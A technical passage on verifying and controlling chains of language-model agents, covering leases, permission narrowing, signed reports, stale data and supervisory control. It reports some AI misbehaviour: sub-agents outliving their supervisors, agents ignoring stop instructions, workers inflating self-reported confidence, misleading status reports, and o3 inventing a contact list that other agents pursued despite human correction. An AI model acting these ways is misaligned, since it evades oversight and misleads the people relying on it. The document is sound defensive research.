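Language-model workers often run as separate programs or on other machines, without anything like Erlang's links. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, describe sub-agents that continue "running invisibly and ungoverned" after their supervisor stops. The basic requirement is a liveness property:

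$$G\,\big((\text{L stopped} \wedge \text{W1 running}) \rightarrow F\,(\text{W1 stopped} \vee \text{W1 has a running supervisor})\big)$$

A new supervisor can be a restarted L or another team lead, but it has to know that W1 exists. In OTP, for example, a restarted supervisor recreates only the children in its original list and loses any it added while running. A language-model lead typically creates all its workers during the job, so it should record each delegation somewhere that survives a crash.

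If the new L doesn't know about W1, it may reassign t1 too early, as O did with its 45-second time-out. A second requirement excludes this:

$$G\,\neg(\text{two running workers have task } t_1)$$

Reid and colleagues recommend three controls for orphaned agents: a supervisor should shut down its sub-agents when it shuts down, every agent should have a limited lifespan, and the platform should cap the number of agents and the resources they use. The first control works for an orderly shutdown, but a crashed supervisor can't send its sub-agents a shutdown signal.

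Even an orderly shutdown can leave orphans, as in a race that OTP's documentation describes. Suppose O tells L to shut down and gives it 5 seconds:

1. L removes its link to W1 so that it can stop W1 in a controlled way.
2. The 5 seconds expire, and O kills L.
3. W1 receives no exit signal, because the link no longer exists, and keeps running.

By default, OTP therefore gives supervisors unlimited time to shut down, but this means O may wait forever if a worker below L never finishes its clean-up.

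### Heartbeats and leases

W1 could notice L's crash by itself if L sent it regular heartbeats. But as with any failure detector, silence might only mean that L is slow. A lease gives W1 a fixed rule for responding to silence. W1 may work until a set time and must then stop unless L has renewed the lease.

Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds and W1 requests a new one every 10 seconds. Both agents need to agree on when the lease ends, even if messages are slow:

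| Event | W1's lease ends, by W1's count | W1's lease ends, by L's count |
|---|---|---|
| W1 sends a request at 0 s | – | – |
| L grants it at 2 s | – | 32 s |
| W1 receives the grant at 3 s | 30 s | 32 s |

W1 starts counting when it sends the request, and L starts when it grants the request. L can't grant a request before W1 sends it, so W1 stops first if their clocks run at the same speed. L can add a small margin in case they don't.

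If L crashes at 4 seconds, W1 stops at 30 seconds at the latest. A restarted L that waits until 32 seconds before reassigning t1 meets the second requirement, though it needs a record of the grant or has to wait a full 30 seconds after its restart. Like the deadlines that Uppaal checks, the lease makes the first requirement a safety property:

$$G\,(\text{time W1 has run without a supervisor} \leq 30\text{ s})$$

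The program that runs W1 has to enforce the lease, because a language model might ignore an instruction to stop. That program should check the lease before each tool call. A payment that W1 requests at 29 seconds may still go through at 33, so the payment service should also check the lease before irreversible steps.

Shorter leases leave orphaned workers less time to do damage, but they stop healthy workers more often when the network is slow. If a stopped worker was only reading data, it has to repeat some work. A worker that is moving records between two databases needs a safe stopping point, because an interruption could leave the records in both or in neither.

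### Revoking a permission during a task

H may also want to take back a permission while the chain is working. Reid and colleagues point out that in a long chain, checking permissions only at the start isn't enough, and that a revocation has to interrupt agents in the middle of a task. They recommend a new check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. For a permission p, such as access to the accounts database, the requirement is

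$$G\,(\text{W1 uses } p \rightarrow p \text{ is not revoked})$$

Sending the revocation down the chain can't guarantee this, because the message may arrive too late, as a withdrawn approval can, or L may have crashed before passing it on. W1 might also check a central list, find that its permission is valid, and act a second after H revokes it. The database itself has to check the permission and carry out the request in one uninterruptible step, as the repaired Remote Agent does with its check and wait. If it can't, short-lived permissions, like leases, at least limit how long W1 can keep acting after the revocation.

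A restart can undo a revocation if L reuses the permissions it stored when it first created W1. The replacement W1 then gets access that H has already withdrawn. L should request current permissions at each restart.

### Restarting a language-model agent

Restarting an Erlang process helps because the process returns to a simple, known starting state. If a rare order of messages caused the crash, the crash probably won't recur. A language-model agent that restarts from its original prompt also returns to a known state, but it loses its record of the figures it found, the approaches that failed, and any corrections it received. It may then repeat hours of work or make a mistake that was already corrected.

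Restarting an agent with its saved context can bring back the fault. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Restarting one of them with its memory and files intact would probably have restored the false belief. None of the agents had crashed, so a supervisor that reacts only to crashes would not have intervened.

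A restart also doesn't reverse what the agent has done outside the chain. Suppose W1 has to pay an invoice:

| Step | Event | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L sends W1 the command to pay invoice 17 | 0 |
| 2 | W1 pays the invoice | 1 |
| 3 | W1 crashes before it reports done | 1 |
| 4 | L restarts W1 and repeats the command | 1 |
| 5 | W1 pays the invoice | 2 |

Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks so that a supervisor can return agents to an earlier state. Restoring a checkpoint from before step 2 would cause the same double payment, because W1 would have no record of the first payment.

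To prevent this, L can attach a unique number to the command, and the payment service can refuse a second payment with the same number. The number should come from L's stored record. If the language model wrote it, the restarted W1 might write "INV-017" where the first had written "17", and the service would accept both. When the recipient can't recognise duplicates, as with ordinary email, W1 can record what it intends to do before acting. If W1 crashes after making this record but before reporting back, L can't tell whether the email was sent and should ask H before sending it again.

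The safety property is

$$G\,(\text{payments for invoice } n \leq 1)$$

To check it, the modeller must allow W1 to crash between any two steps and must store the number of payments outside W1. If the number were one of W1's variables, a restart would reset it to zero, and the model checker would count the second payment as the first.

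## Permissions and the reliability of reports

The agents in a chain can answer every command, avoid deadlock and escalate their problems, and still do the wrong thing. Suppose L commands W1 to pay invoice 17 because W2 has reported that the goods arrived. L may have no authority to order payments, or W2's report may be false. The report may have been true in the morning, before the company sent the goods back. In each case the messages look the same as in a correct run, so the formulas for responsiveness, deadlock freedom and escalation still hold.

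A modeller has to ask separately whether an agent may issue a command, whether a report is true, and whether it is still true when another agent acts on it. Proofs work best for permissions. For reports, they can usually show only that agents carry out certain checks.

### Authority that only narrows

An agent's scope is the set of actions it may take. Narrowing is the rule that an agent never delegates more than it holds. For the sales report, the scopes might be:

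| Agent | Scope |
|---|---|
| O | read revenue, read costs, write report |
| L | read revenue, read costs, write report |
| W1 | read revenue |
| W2 | read costs |

Let σ₀ be the scope that H grants at the top, and σᵢ the scope of the agent i levels below H. The rule is σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ. It implies an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state:

$$\sigma_i \subseteq \sigma_0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

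The proof is by induction along the chain. O's scope lies within H's grant because the rule applies to H's delegation to O. If the scope of agent i lies within H's grant, then so does the scope of agent i+1, because σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ ⊆ σ₀. Unlike a search through states, this argument covers chains of any length.

The proof assumes that a trusted program applies the rule to every delegation and that agents have no other source of permissions. The second assumption can easily fail. If W1 also works for another team lead, who lets it send email, W1 holds a permission that H never granted. The program that carries out W1's actions therefore has to identify which delegation each action belongs to.

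*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. None of them narrows an agent's permissions by default at each delegation. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent with its supervisor's full credential could take all 8,100 possible actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when the credential covered only its task. This difference follows almost directly from the set-up, and both researchers work for a company that sells controls for narrowing permissions. But the simulation does show that without narrowing, the possible damage grows with the size of the system instead of the size of the task.

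Suitable credentials already exist. Dantuluri and Sundi point to Macaroons and Biscuit, two kinds of token that let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. L could add "revenue only" to its own token and pass the restricted token to W1.

Narrowing limits what W1 can do by itself, but not what L does on its behalf. If L is allowed to read the payroll table and sends W1 a copy on request, W1 has data outside its scope even though every scope in the chain is correct. L's program therefore needs a rule about what it may pass on.

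### SentinelAgent

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, builds narrowing into a system for chains of agents that work across US government agencies. An ordinary program, the Delegation Authority Service, issues a signed token for each delegation, and agents can't sign tokens themselves. Each token contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the token above it. The system has seven properties:

| Property | Requirement |
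|---|---|
| P1 | Each token's scope lies within the scope of the token above it |
| P2 | Each sub-task fits the user's original request |
| P3 | Every policy that applies to the original request also applies further down |
| P4 | An auditor can trace any action back to the person who started the chain |
| P5 | After the system detects a violation, only a limited number of unauthorised actions can follow |
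| P6 | Agents make only the calls to outside software that their token lists |
| P7 | Agents return only permitted types of output |

P5 is weaker than it sounds. High-risk tools, such as those that delete records, need permission for every use, so the limit on uses without permission is zero. Low-risk tools have no such limit, because only a later audit covers them.

Patil modelled every property except P2 in TLA+. The TLC model checker searched two versions of the model, the larger with 2,744,789 states, and found no violations. In models of those sizes, no order of issuing, using and revoking tokens breaks any of the six properties.

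This is unsurprising for P1, because the service signs a token only after checking that its scope lies within the scope above it. Patil describes the properties as "enforced by construction". If the model's step for issuing tokens includes the same check, only another step could break P1. The search is more informative about how the rules interact, for example when a revocation overlaps with a new delegation.

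The search doesn't cover the code, a prototype of about 350 lines. As Patil acknowledges, P1 fails if the program tests scopes incorrectly. P7 shows how a model and a program could differ. Its definition allows only output types on a permitted list, but one description of the protocol blocks only types on a prohibited list, so a type on neither list would be blocked under the definition and allowed under the description. TLC could confirm P7 for a model of the definition while the code followed the description. The prototype passed 29 tests of unusual inputs, which is useful evidence but far from a proof.

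Patil also wrote a benchmark of 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 legitimate requests. The system stopped every attack and let every legitimate request through. But Patil designed both the attacks and the defence, and constructed each category of attack so that P2, P6 or P7 could catch it. The perfect score shows that the parts work as intended, but not how the system would do against someone else's attacks.

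P6 and P7 stopped all 150 attacks without help from P2, the intent check. P2 relies mainly on a classifier that compares the description of a sub-task with the user's request. After training on 190 examples, the classifier recognised 88.3 percent of malicious sub-tasks, up from 1.7 percent. In a separate test, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 requests written to mislead it.

Better training can't fully solve this, because the same words can describe a legitimate task or a harmful one. A request to assess applicants' records for ineligibility could lead to a fair review or a discriminatory one. The intent check can stop some bad delegations early, but the other guarantees shouldn't depend on it.

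### Budgets and combinations of actions

Narrowing considers each action separately. W1 may need to read customer records and to send email, although nobody wants it to email the records. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore gives a scope four parts: permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited combinations of actions X. When L delegates to W1, the system combines L's scope with the scope for W1's role:

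$$R_{\text{W1}} = R_{\text{L}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \qquad X_{\text{W1}} = X_{\text{L}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

A and D follow the same rule as R, so permissions can only shrink along the chain and prohibitions can only accumulate. A program outside the language model records the actions in a session and blocks any that would complete a prohibited combination.

Muruaga extends the induction proof to budgets. Each resource has a damage value between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's damage value is at most the agent's ceiling minus the budget already used. Under the theorem, the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one level to the next.

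This holds only if a worker inherits the budget its supervisor has already used:

| Agent | Ceiling | Already used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| W1, if its count starts at zero | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| W1, if it inherits L's count | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If W1's count starts at zero, W1 can use a resource with a value of 0.55 that L can no longer use, even though W1's ceiling is lower than L's. The theorem also covers only a single chain. When L has two workers, they should share one count, because otherwise each could use all of L's remaining budget.

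A second theorem states that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It assumes that the program checks actions one at a time and that the list X contains at least one necessary pair of actions for every such outcome. In a test on InjecAgent, a benchmark by other researchers, the system blocked all 544 attempts at data theft when the list was complete. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 percent of the thefts succeeded. Another 510 attacks aimed to do direct harm, and 60.4 percent of them succeeded even with the complete list, because a single permitted action was enough.

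Muruaga also handles intent differently from Patil, by having the user declare in advance which resources and actions the task needs. The program then compares each action with this declaration. The comparison is exact, so it doesn't depend on a classifier's judgment, but it can't distinguish a harmful action from a requested one of the same type. In tests on AgentDojo, another benchmark, the restrictions reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions.

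The induction proof covers chains of any length, whereas TLC searched SentinelAgent's model only up to a fixed size. Neither result proves anything about the running code. Muruaga tested the code on 99 chains with two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result.

### What a signed report proves

An agent with exactly the right permissions can still report the wrong revenue. O usually can't check W1's work directly, because O may have no agreement with W1 that allows it, or L may not want to reveal whom it uses. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose delegated monitoring, in which L monitors W1 and sends O a short, cryptographically signed report on W1's performance with its next status report. Their example report lists a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. O then monitors how well L monitors W1.

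A valid signature proves that someone with L's key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the text is right:

| What W1 delivered | What L did | What O receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | Checked them | "done", validly signed |
| Wrong figures | Checked them but missed the error | "done", validly signed |
| Wrong figures | Signed without checking | "done", validly signed |

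Likewise, if L summarises "blocked" as "working", a signature only shows O that the misleading word came from L. But L can't deny having sent the report, so O can keep a record of how often L's reports turn out to be wrong.

O therefore needs evidence about L's checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify L's monitoring. O can also recheck some of the figures L has approved. If O recomputes 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 6 percent of the approved figures are wrong. This bound applies to future reports only if W1 and L keep working in the same way.

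A model checker can verify that L never skips its check:

$$G\,\big(\text{L reports done}(t_1) \rightarrow \text{check}(t_1)\text{ has passed}\big)$$

The formula is useful only if an ordinary program performs the check, for example by comparing W1's total with the ledger. If L's language model decides whether the check has passed, the formula shows only that L claimed to have checked.

Some results are much easier to check than others. A program can check a revenue total by recomputing it, but it can't check an explanation of why revenue fell in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each part. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs. W1 could use one to prove that it added up confidential records correctly without revealing them, but the proof wouldn't show that the records were complete.

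### Delegates' claims about themselves

Some designs let workers state how reliable they are. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, presents the LLM Delegate Protocol, in which a result can carry a confidence score, the source of the score (such as "self-report") and a field that states whether anyone has verified the result. In one experiment, a language model combined the answers of three workers on 15 tasks, and another model graded the combined answers from 1 to 10:

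| Information about the workers' confidence | Average grade |
|---|---|
| None | 7.85 |
| Accurate | 7.65 |
| Misleading | 6.85 |

In the misleading condition, one worker's answer had an inflated confidence score of 0.99 and a "verified" label. Prakash concludes that unverified confidence scores are worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because the grades varied so much that a difference of one point over 15 tasks could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't support the verification field as a remedy, since the misleading answers had that field filled in. Unless O knows who set the label, it has to treat "verified" as an unverified claim.

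Self-reports can also distort the choice of worker. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a supervisor with ten workers, three of which exaggerated their quality:

| How the supervisor chooses | Average quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| By the workers' own claims | 0.55 |
| By attested quality | 0.95 |

The exaggerating workers made the three highest claims, so a supervisor that trusted claims always chose one of them. The simulation used each worker's true quality as its attested quality, so 0.95 is the result of perfect attestation. In further simulations, relying on workers' claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 configurations, mostly when at least 30 percent of the workers exaggerated substantially. In a test with three versions of Claude on ten tasks, relying on self-claims also produced a lower average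 grade than choosing at random, 8.90 compared with 9.30. Relying on attested quality scored 9.30, the same as random choice.

The extended protocol labels each quality claim with its source: the worker itself, measurements from earlier jobs, a trusted organisation or an outside benchmark. It also labels each result according to whether the worker, another agent, a tool or a person has verified it. A modeller can use these labels in a safety property for a report r:

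$$G\,\big(\text{L pays on the basis of } r \rightarrow \text{a tool or a person has verified } r\big)$$

Prakash hasn't built the system of trusted issuers and signatures that attested claims would need. Until one exists, a false label could satisfy the formula.

### Reports that are out of date

A language model may take seconds or minutes to generate its next step, and the information it has read can change in the meantime. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* calls this fault stale-generation and defines it in TLA+. The model divides an agent's operation into reading from a shared memory, generating, and writing the result. Suppose W1 keeps its revenue report in such a memory:

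| Time | Event | Revenue in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L reads W1's report and starts writing the sales report | $1.2 million |
| 1 | W1 finds a missing account and corrects its report | $1.4 million |
| 2 | L stores a sales report based on $1.2 million | $1.4 million |

The anomaly occurs when another agent changes a value between L's reading and L's writing:

$$\text{read}_L < \text{write}_{W1} < \text{write}_L \;\wedge\; \text{value}_{\text{read by L}} \neq \text{value}_{\text{written by W1}}$$

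TLC found a five-state counterexample of this form with two agents and one stored value. Signing W1's first report wouldn't reveal the fault, because the signature would still be valid.

The system can prevent the anomaly by locking the revenue report until L has finished, so that W1 waits. Or it can let W1 go ahead, check at the end whether anything L read has changed, and have L start again if so. The paper gives machine-checked proofs that both methods work. Giving L a consistent copy of the memory isn't enough, because the copy can go out of date while L is generating. In tests, locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking at the end added about 8 percent to token use on one workload.

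Stale-generation doesn't always matter. If W1 changes the figure to $1.4 million and back to $1.2 million before L writes, this still counts as an anomaly under the definition, although L's figure is current. In the paper's measurements, the newer value would have changed the agent's decision in 0 to 100 percent of detected cases, depending on the agent's role.

The definition also misses some outdated reports, because it covers only changes in the shared memory. If a customer pays after W1 has read the ledger and W1 doesn't update its report, L uses an old figure without any anomaly. A limit on the age of reports helps here:

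$$G\,\big(\text{L acts on } r \rightarrow \text{age}(r) \leq 5 \text{ minutes}\big)$$

The age of the information has to be measured from when W1 read the ledger, not from when L signed its summary. If W1, L and O each report every ten minutes, H's latest information about W1 can be 30 minutes old, even if O's signature is new. Each level should therefore pass on the time when W1 read the ledger.

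L's program should check the report before it pays, because a check at the end of the operation comes too late for a payment already sent. The report must not change between the check and the payment, just as a permission must not be revoked between the check and the action. The system can lock the report until the payment is complete, or L can include the report's version number in the payment request and the payment service can compare it with the current version in the same step as the payment.

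## Checking large hierarchies

TLC could search every state of SentinelAgent's larger model because there were fewer than three million. A realistic chain has far more. If each of k agents has n states, there are up to

$$n^k$$

combinations, and messages waiting in queues multiply that number again. L and its two workers have 108 combinations. With 20 workers, the number is 12 × 3²⁰, or about 42 billion, even if L needs no extra states to keep track of them.

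### The growth of the CMS model

Hwong and colleagues measured this growth on the Wheel by changing the number of sectors in their model:

| Sectors | States |
|---|---|
| 2 | just under 5 million |
| 3 | about 800 million |
| 4 | 120 billion |

Their tools, which handle large sets of states at once instead of listing them individually, took about a minute for two sectors and half a day for four. The real Wheel has twelve. If each additional sector also multiplied the number of states by about 150, it would have around 3 × 10²⁸ states. A computer a million times faster could handle fewer than three more sectors in the same time.

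Hwong and colleagues call 10^30,000 states "a very conservative estimate" for the whole control system. This corresponds to 30,000 machines with ten states each (an average machine has five logical states and two phases). The abstract of a later University of Maryland talk, *Using model checking to improve the quality of complex industrial software*, gives at least 10^27,500 states for 27,500 machines, also ten per machine.

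No search will get through such a model, so the remedies all avoid building it.

### Checking one class at a time

To find loops in the when clauses, Hwong and colleagues modelled a single machine and its children. A machine can have any number of children, so they had to work out how many to include in the model. Let the machine have n states and each child class t have nₜ states. By their theorem, the search finds every loop if it considers paths of at most n steps in a model with nₜ children of each class.

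In the State Manager Language version of the running example, L has five states and so does each worker. A model with five workers and paths of five steps therefore covers an L with 500 workers. This works because L's conditions depend only on whether ANY or ALL workers are in a given state. Suppose 300 workers are in DONE, 199 in WORKING and one in FAILED. Keeping one worker from each group and removing the other 497 leaves "ANY worker in FAILED" true and "ALL workers in DONE" false. No other condition of this kind changes, so L takes the same steps as before. There are never more than five groups, because a worker has only five states. If there are fewer, copies of the remaining workers can fill the empty places without affecting any condition.

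This argument fails for conditions that count workers. "More than half of the workers are in DONE" is true when 300 of 500 workers are in DONE but false when one of three is. "At least two workers are in FAILED" is easier to handle, because the modeller can keep two workers from each group and check models with up to ten workers. A developer who wants L to be easy to check therefore has a reason to write its rules with ANY and ALL.

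A model with five workers also fails to cover the case where L has no workers. In that case, every condition with ALL is true at the same time, which cannot happen with five workers. A loop that occurs only before L has created any workers therefore needs a separate check.

The theorem covers only loops within a single *when* phase, while the children's states stay the same. It doesn't cover faults in message exchange, such as the deadlock in which an idle worker couldn't accept a cancel. But many useful questions concern one machine at a time. According to the talk abstract, the team could check the complete control system in minutes by turning specific such questions into satisfiability problems.

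*Parameterized Verification of Disjunctive Timed Networks* (2023) gives a similar bound for agents that have clocks and change state during the run. In the networks it covers, an agent may take certain steps only if some other agent is in a particular state. If these conditions mention k states, and agents can stay in those states indefinitely, then m + k agents are enough to check any property of m agents. For example, if the conditions mention three states, a model with five workers is enough to check that two workers never write to the database at once.

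### Identical workers

If W1 and W2 ran the same program and could do each other's jobs, the states (waiting, busy, idle) and (waiting, idle, busy) would differ only in the workers' names. A model checker would need to search only one of them. It could also drop the names and store only how many workers are idle, busy and held. Twenty workers can be divided among three states in 231 ways, so L and its workers would have 2,772 combinations instead of 42 billion.

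*Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) explains that when agents are indistinguishable, these counts fully determine the system's state, which makes many verification problems decidable even with no limit on the number of agents. Soter relies on the same idea when it counts Erlang processes.

Hwong and colleagues had not yet tried symmetry reduction on the Wheel. Treating its twelve sectors as interchangeable can merge at most 12! (about 479 million) states into one. If the full Wheel has 3 × 10²⁸ states, at least 6 × 10¹⁹ would remain, so symmetry between the sectors isn't enough by itself. Using the symmetry among the machines inside each sector would reduce the number further.

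The workers must also be interchangeable from L's point of view. They aren't in the running example, because they have different jobs and L always commands W1 first. Workers with different permissions are not interchangeable either. If a requirement concerns only one worker, the modeller can keep that worker separate and count the rest.

A formal model can represent language-model workers with the same tools and permissions as identical, even if their answers differ, because it includes a branch for every possible answer.

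### Contracts between levels

A model checker can also examine L without its workers' programs if it has a contract that describes how they behave. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes the central claim as

$$\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle P\rangle$$

which means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. Here M is L, and P might be the requirement that L never counts the job as finished while a worker is still busy. A is the contract for the workers. For example, it could require each worker to accept cancel at any time and to report done only when it has stopped working on its task.

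The modeller then makes two smaller checks, first that L together with A satisfies P, and second that A permits every run of the workers. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that P then holds for L and the real workers. If some run of L with the real workers violated P, A would permit the workers' part of that run, so L could also violate P with A, which the first check has ruled out.

Conversely, whenever the whole system satisfies P, some contract makes both checks succeed. But the proof uses the workers' complete programs as the contract, which saves no work. It is hard to find a contract that is much simpler than the programs and still strong enough to prove P.

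Suppose O has ten states and delegates to three team leads, each with two workers, and each team has up to 108 combinations of states. The combined model then has up to 10 × 108³ combinations, or about 12.6 million. If O's contract for each team has only three states, the model for checking O has at most 270 combinations and the model for checking a team has about 108. Adding a fourth team under the same contract requires checking only that team, provided the check of O already allows for a fourth.

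If every level could use the same contract, the result could be proved for chains of any depth by induction, as in the proof that permissions only narrow. The inductive step would be to prove that L meets the contract towards O whenever its workers meet it towards L. The running example would need a small change first, because L confirms a cancellation to O but its workers don't confirm one to L.

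Contracts for language-model agents usually concern their tool calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays refunds. Its contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and, on that assumption, guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the policy service fails, the guarantee no longer applies, so the chain needs a fallback rule, such as paying no refunds until the service is back.

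It is also harder to show that such an agent meets its contract. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that classical methods don't transfer directly, because the specification is in prompts and the agent's behaviour is random. Suppose each of ten workers meets its contract in 99 percent of jobs. If their failures are independent, all ten meet their contracts in about 90.4 percent of jobs. But workers that use the same language model may well fail on the same jobs, and without independence the figure can be from 90 to 99 percent.

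### Contracts that depend on each other

Contracts can also run in both directions. Suppose W1 needs L's approval for a query, and the two agents have these contracts:

- W1 eventually reports if L eventually approves the query.
- L eventually approves the query if W1 eventually reports.

It is tempting to conclude that both things will happen. But if W1 waits for the approval and L waits for the report, neither ever happens and both contracts hold, because neither condition is ever met. In symbols,

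$$(F\,\text{approve} \rightarrow F\,\text{report}) \wedge (F\,\text{report} \rightarrow F\,\text{approve})$$

is true in a run where the agents do nothing at all.

Circular contracts can work for safety properties. Suppose each agent promises to follow the rules at every step as long as the other has followed them at all earlier steps. If an agent broke a rule, there would be a first violation. The other agent would have followed the rules at every earlier step, so the agent that broke the rule would also have broken its contract. This argument doesn't work for liveness properties, because they have no first moment of failure.

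*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes several approaches to the problem. Amir Pnueli's method for liveness uses well-founded induction, in which each promise may rely only on promises that come earlier in some order, so the chain of reasons must end. Eugene Stark gave a rule for liveness properties that don't depend on each other circularly, and Kenneth McMillan later gave one that permits some circular reasoning.

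Ordering a supervision chain by level doesn't work when workers need approvals. O relies on L's answers and L relies on its workers' answers, but a worker that needs approval relies on the agent above it. *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate, orders liveness promises in layers. In the example, L's promise to answer approval requests goes in the bottom layer, and W1's promise to report goes above it. L must then answer the request without waiting for W1's report, which is the same repair as before.

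### Computing a controller from the requirements

The methods described so far check programs that somebody has already written. In supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham proposed in 1982, an algorithm computes the program. The modeller describes the plant, which is everything the agents could do without restrictions, and the requirements they have to meet. The resulting program watches the agents and forbids some of their steps. The theory calls this program a supervisor, but we call it a controller here because it doesn't delegate tasks.

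In the theory, a controller can forbid controllable events, such as granting a lock or sending a payment, but not uncontrollable events, such as a crash or a human's refusal. A language-model agent's tool call is controllable if it passes through software that can block it, but the tool's reply is uncontrollable.

According to Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues (2025), in *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, a controller computed for a whole system has four properties:

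- **Safety:** the controlled system meets all the requirements.
- **Controllability:** the controller forbids only controllable events.
- **Non-blocking:** the system can always still reach a marked state, such as one in which every job is finished.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** the controller forbids no more than necessary.

As with ZipperGen's theorem, non-blocking means that the agents can finish, not that they will.

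The two workers both need the accounts database and the report template. W1 locks the database first, W2 locks the template first, and each does its job once. The controller decides who gets a lock. The algorithm finds one state from which the workers can't finish, where W1 holds the database and W2 holds the template. It removes this state by forbidding the controller to give W2 the template while W1 holds the database, or to give W1 the database while W2 holds the template. The workers can finish from every remaining state, so the algorithm stops. Either worker may still go first, and neither worker's program has to change.

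If the template is instead an ordinary file that W2 can take without asking, the controller can't forbid this step, so the state in which W1 holds only the database is no longer safe. The algorithm removes that state too and forbids giving W1 the database until W2 has finished.

A controller may also have too little information. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states the classical result that a controller can enforce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. Roughly, a specification is observable if histories that look the same to the controller never require different decisions. If L reports "working" to O both when W1 is busy and when it is blocked, no controller that sees only O's messages can cancel just the blocked jobs.

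Computing one controller for a large system with this method takes too much memory. Baubekova and colleagues divide the system into a tree and compute a small controller for each node. Together, the controllers ensure safety and controllability. But they are certain to be non-blocking and maximally permissive only if the requirements are prefix-closed, which means that every beginning of an acceptable run is acceptable too. For requirements that aren't prefix-closed, such as a requirement to finish the report, somebody has to check separately that the controllers don't block each other. For example, one controller might make W1 wait for W2 while another makes W2 wait for W1.

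The way the modeller divides the system also matters. Baubekova and colleagues tried three divisions of a production cell with six components, including a robot with two arms, and 12 requirements. They added up the states of the controlled subsystems:

| Division | Total states |
|---|---|
| Groups of components | 18,118 |
| One arm treated as shared by the whole system | 125,880 |
| Shared components identified within groups as well | 5,089 |

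In a supervision chain, the accounts database might correspond to the robot arm. If O has to enforce every rule about the database, O's controller can become very large. The algorithm places each requirement as low in the tree as it can, so a rule that concerns only L's team would go in L's controller.

### Refining a high-level controller

O may not want to know how L gets its results. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018), in *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, asked when one can compute a controller for a simplified model of an agent and fill in the details later. They used a delivery agent as their example:

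| High-level action | Detailed steps |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Road i, then road a |
| Take route B | Road b1, or road b2 at night |
| Take route C | Road i, then road c |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| Delay (uncontrollable) | Bad weather or road maintenance |

An express shipment must arrive without delay, and delays can happen only at the end of route C. The high-level controller therefore forbids route C and leaves one plan, which is to take route A, then route B, and then deliver. A second step works out the permitted details of each action, which gives two runs, one with each version of route B. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this procedure permits exactly the same complete runs as the maximally permissive supervisor for the detailed model. The procedure usually takes much less computation, because the second step searches one high-level action at a time and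 can do so while the agent is running.

The proof requires the two models to match on which actions are possible and what effects they have. The detailed steps must show which high-level action the agent has completed, and the agent must complete one action before it starts the next. Controllability must also be the same in both, so that whenever the high-level controller can permit some actions and forbid others, a detailed controller can do the same.

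That last condition fails easily. Suppose O's model has two controllable actions, "get the report approved" and "get the report rejected". Both begin when L submits the report, and the reviewer's answer is uncontrollable. A high-level controller could permit the first action and forbid the second, but no detailed controller can enforce this, because L can only decide whether to submit. The model should instead have one controllable action, "submit", followed by two uncontrollable ones, "approved" and "rejected".

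The theorem concerns a single agent described at two levels. To apply it to a supervision chain, one can treat L and its workers as one agent. But W1 and W2 work at the same time, so "get the revenue" and "get the costs" would overlap, which the conditions exclude. O's model therefore needs a single action such as "collect the figures". The basic result also assumes complete information about the starting situation. Banihashemi and colleagues extend it to some cases of incomplete information, but leave agents that learn new facts during the job to future work.

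### Chains that create agents while they run

A language-model lead may create workers during a job, so the number of agents may be unknown in advance. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, note that verifying a system for every number of agents is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every system. They define a class of systems for which such verification is possible and add their method to MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems.

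They look for a cutoff, a number of agents c such that checking the system with c agents settles the question for all larger numbers. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) cites a result by Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi that gives a cutoff of two for agents passing a single token around a ring, provided the property concerns one agent at a time. The CMS bound on children is similar, but it applies only to loops.

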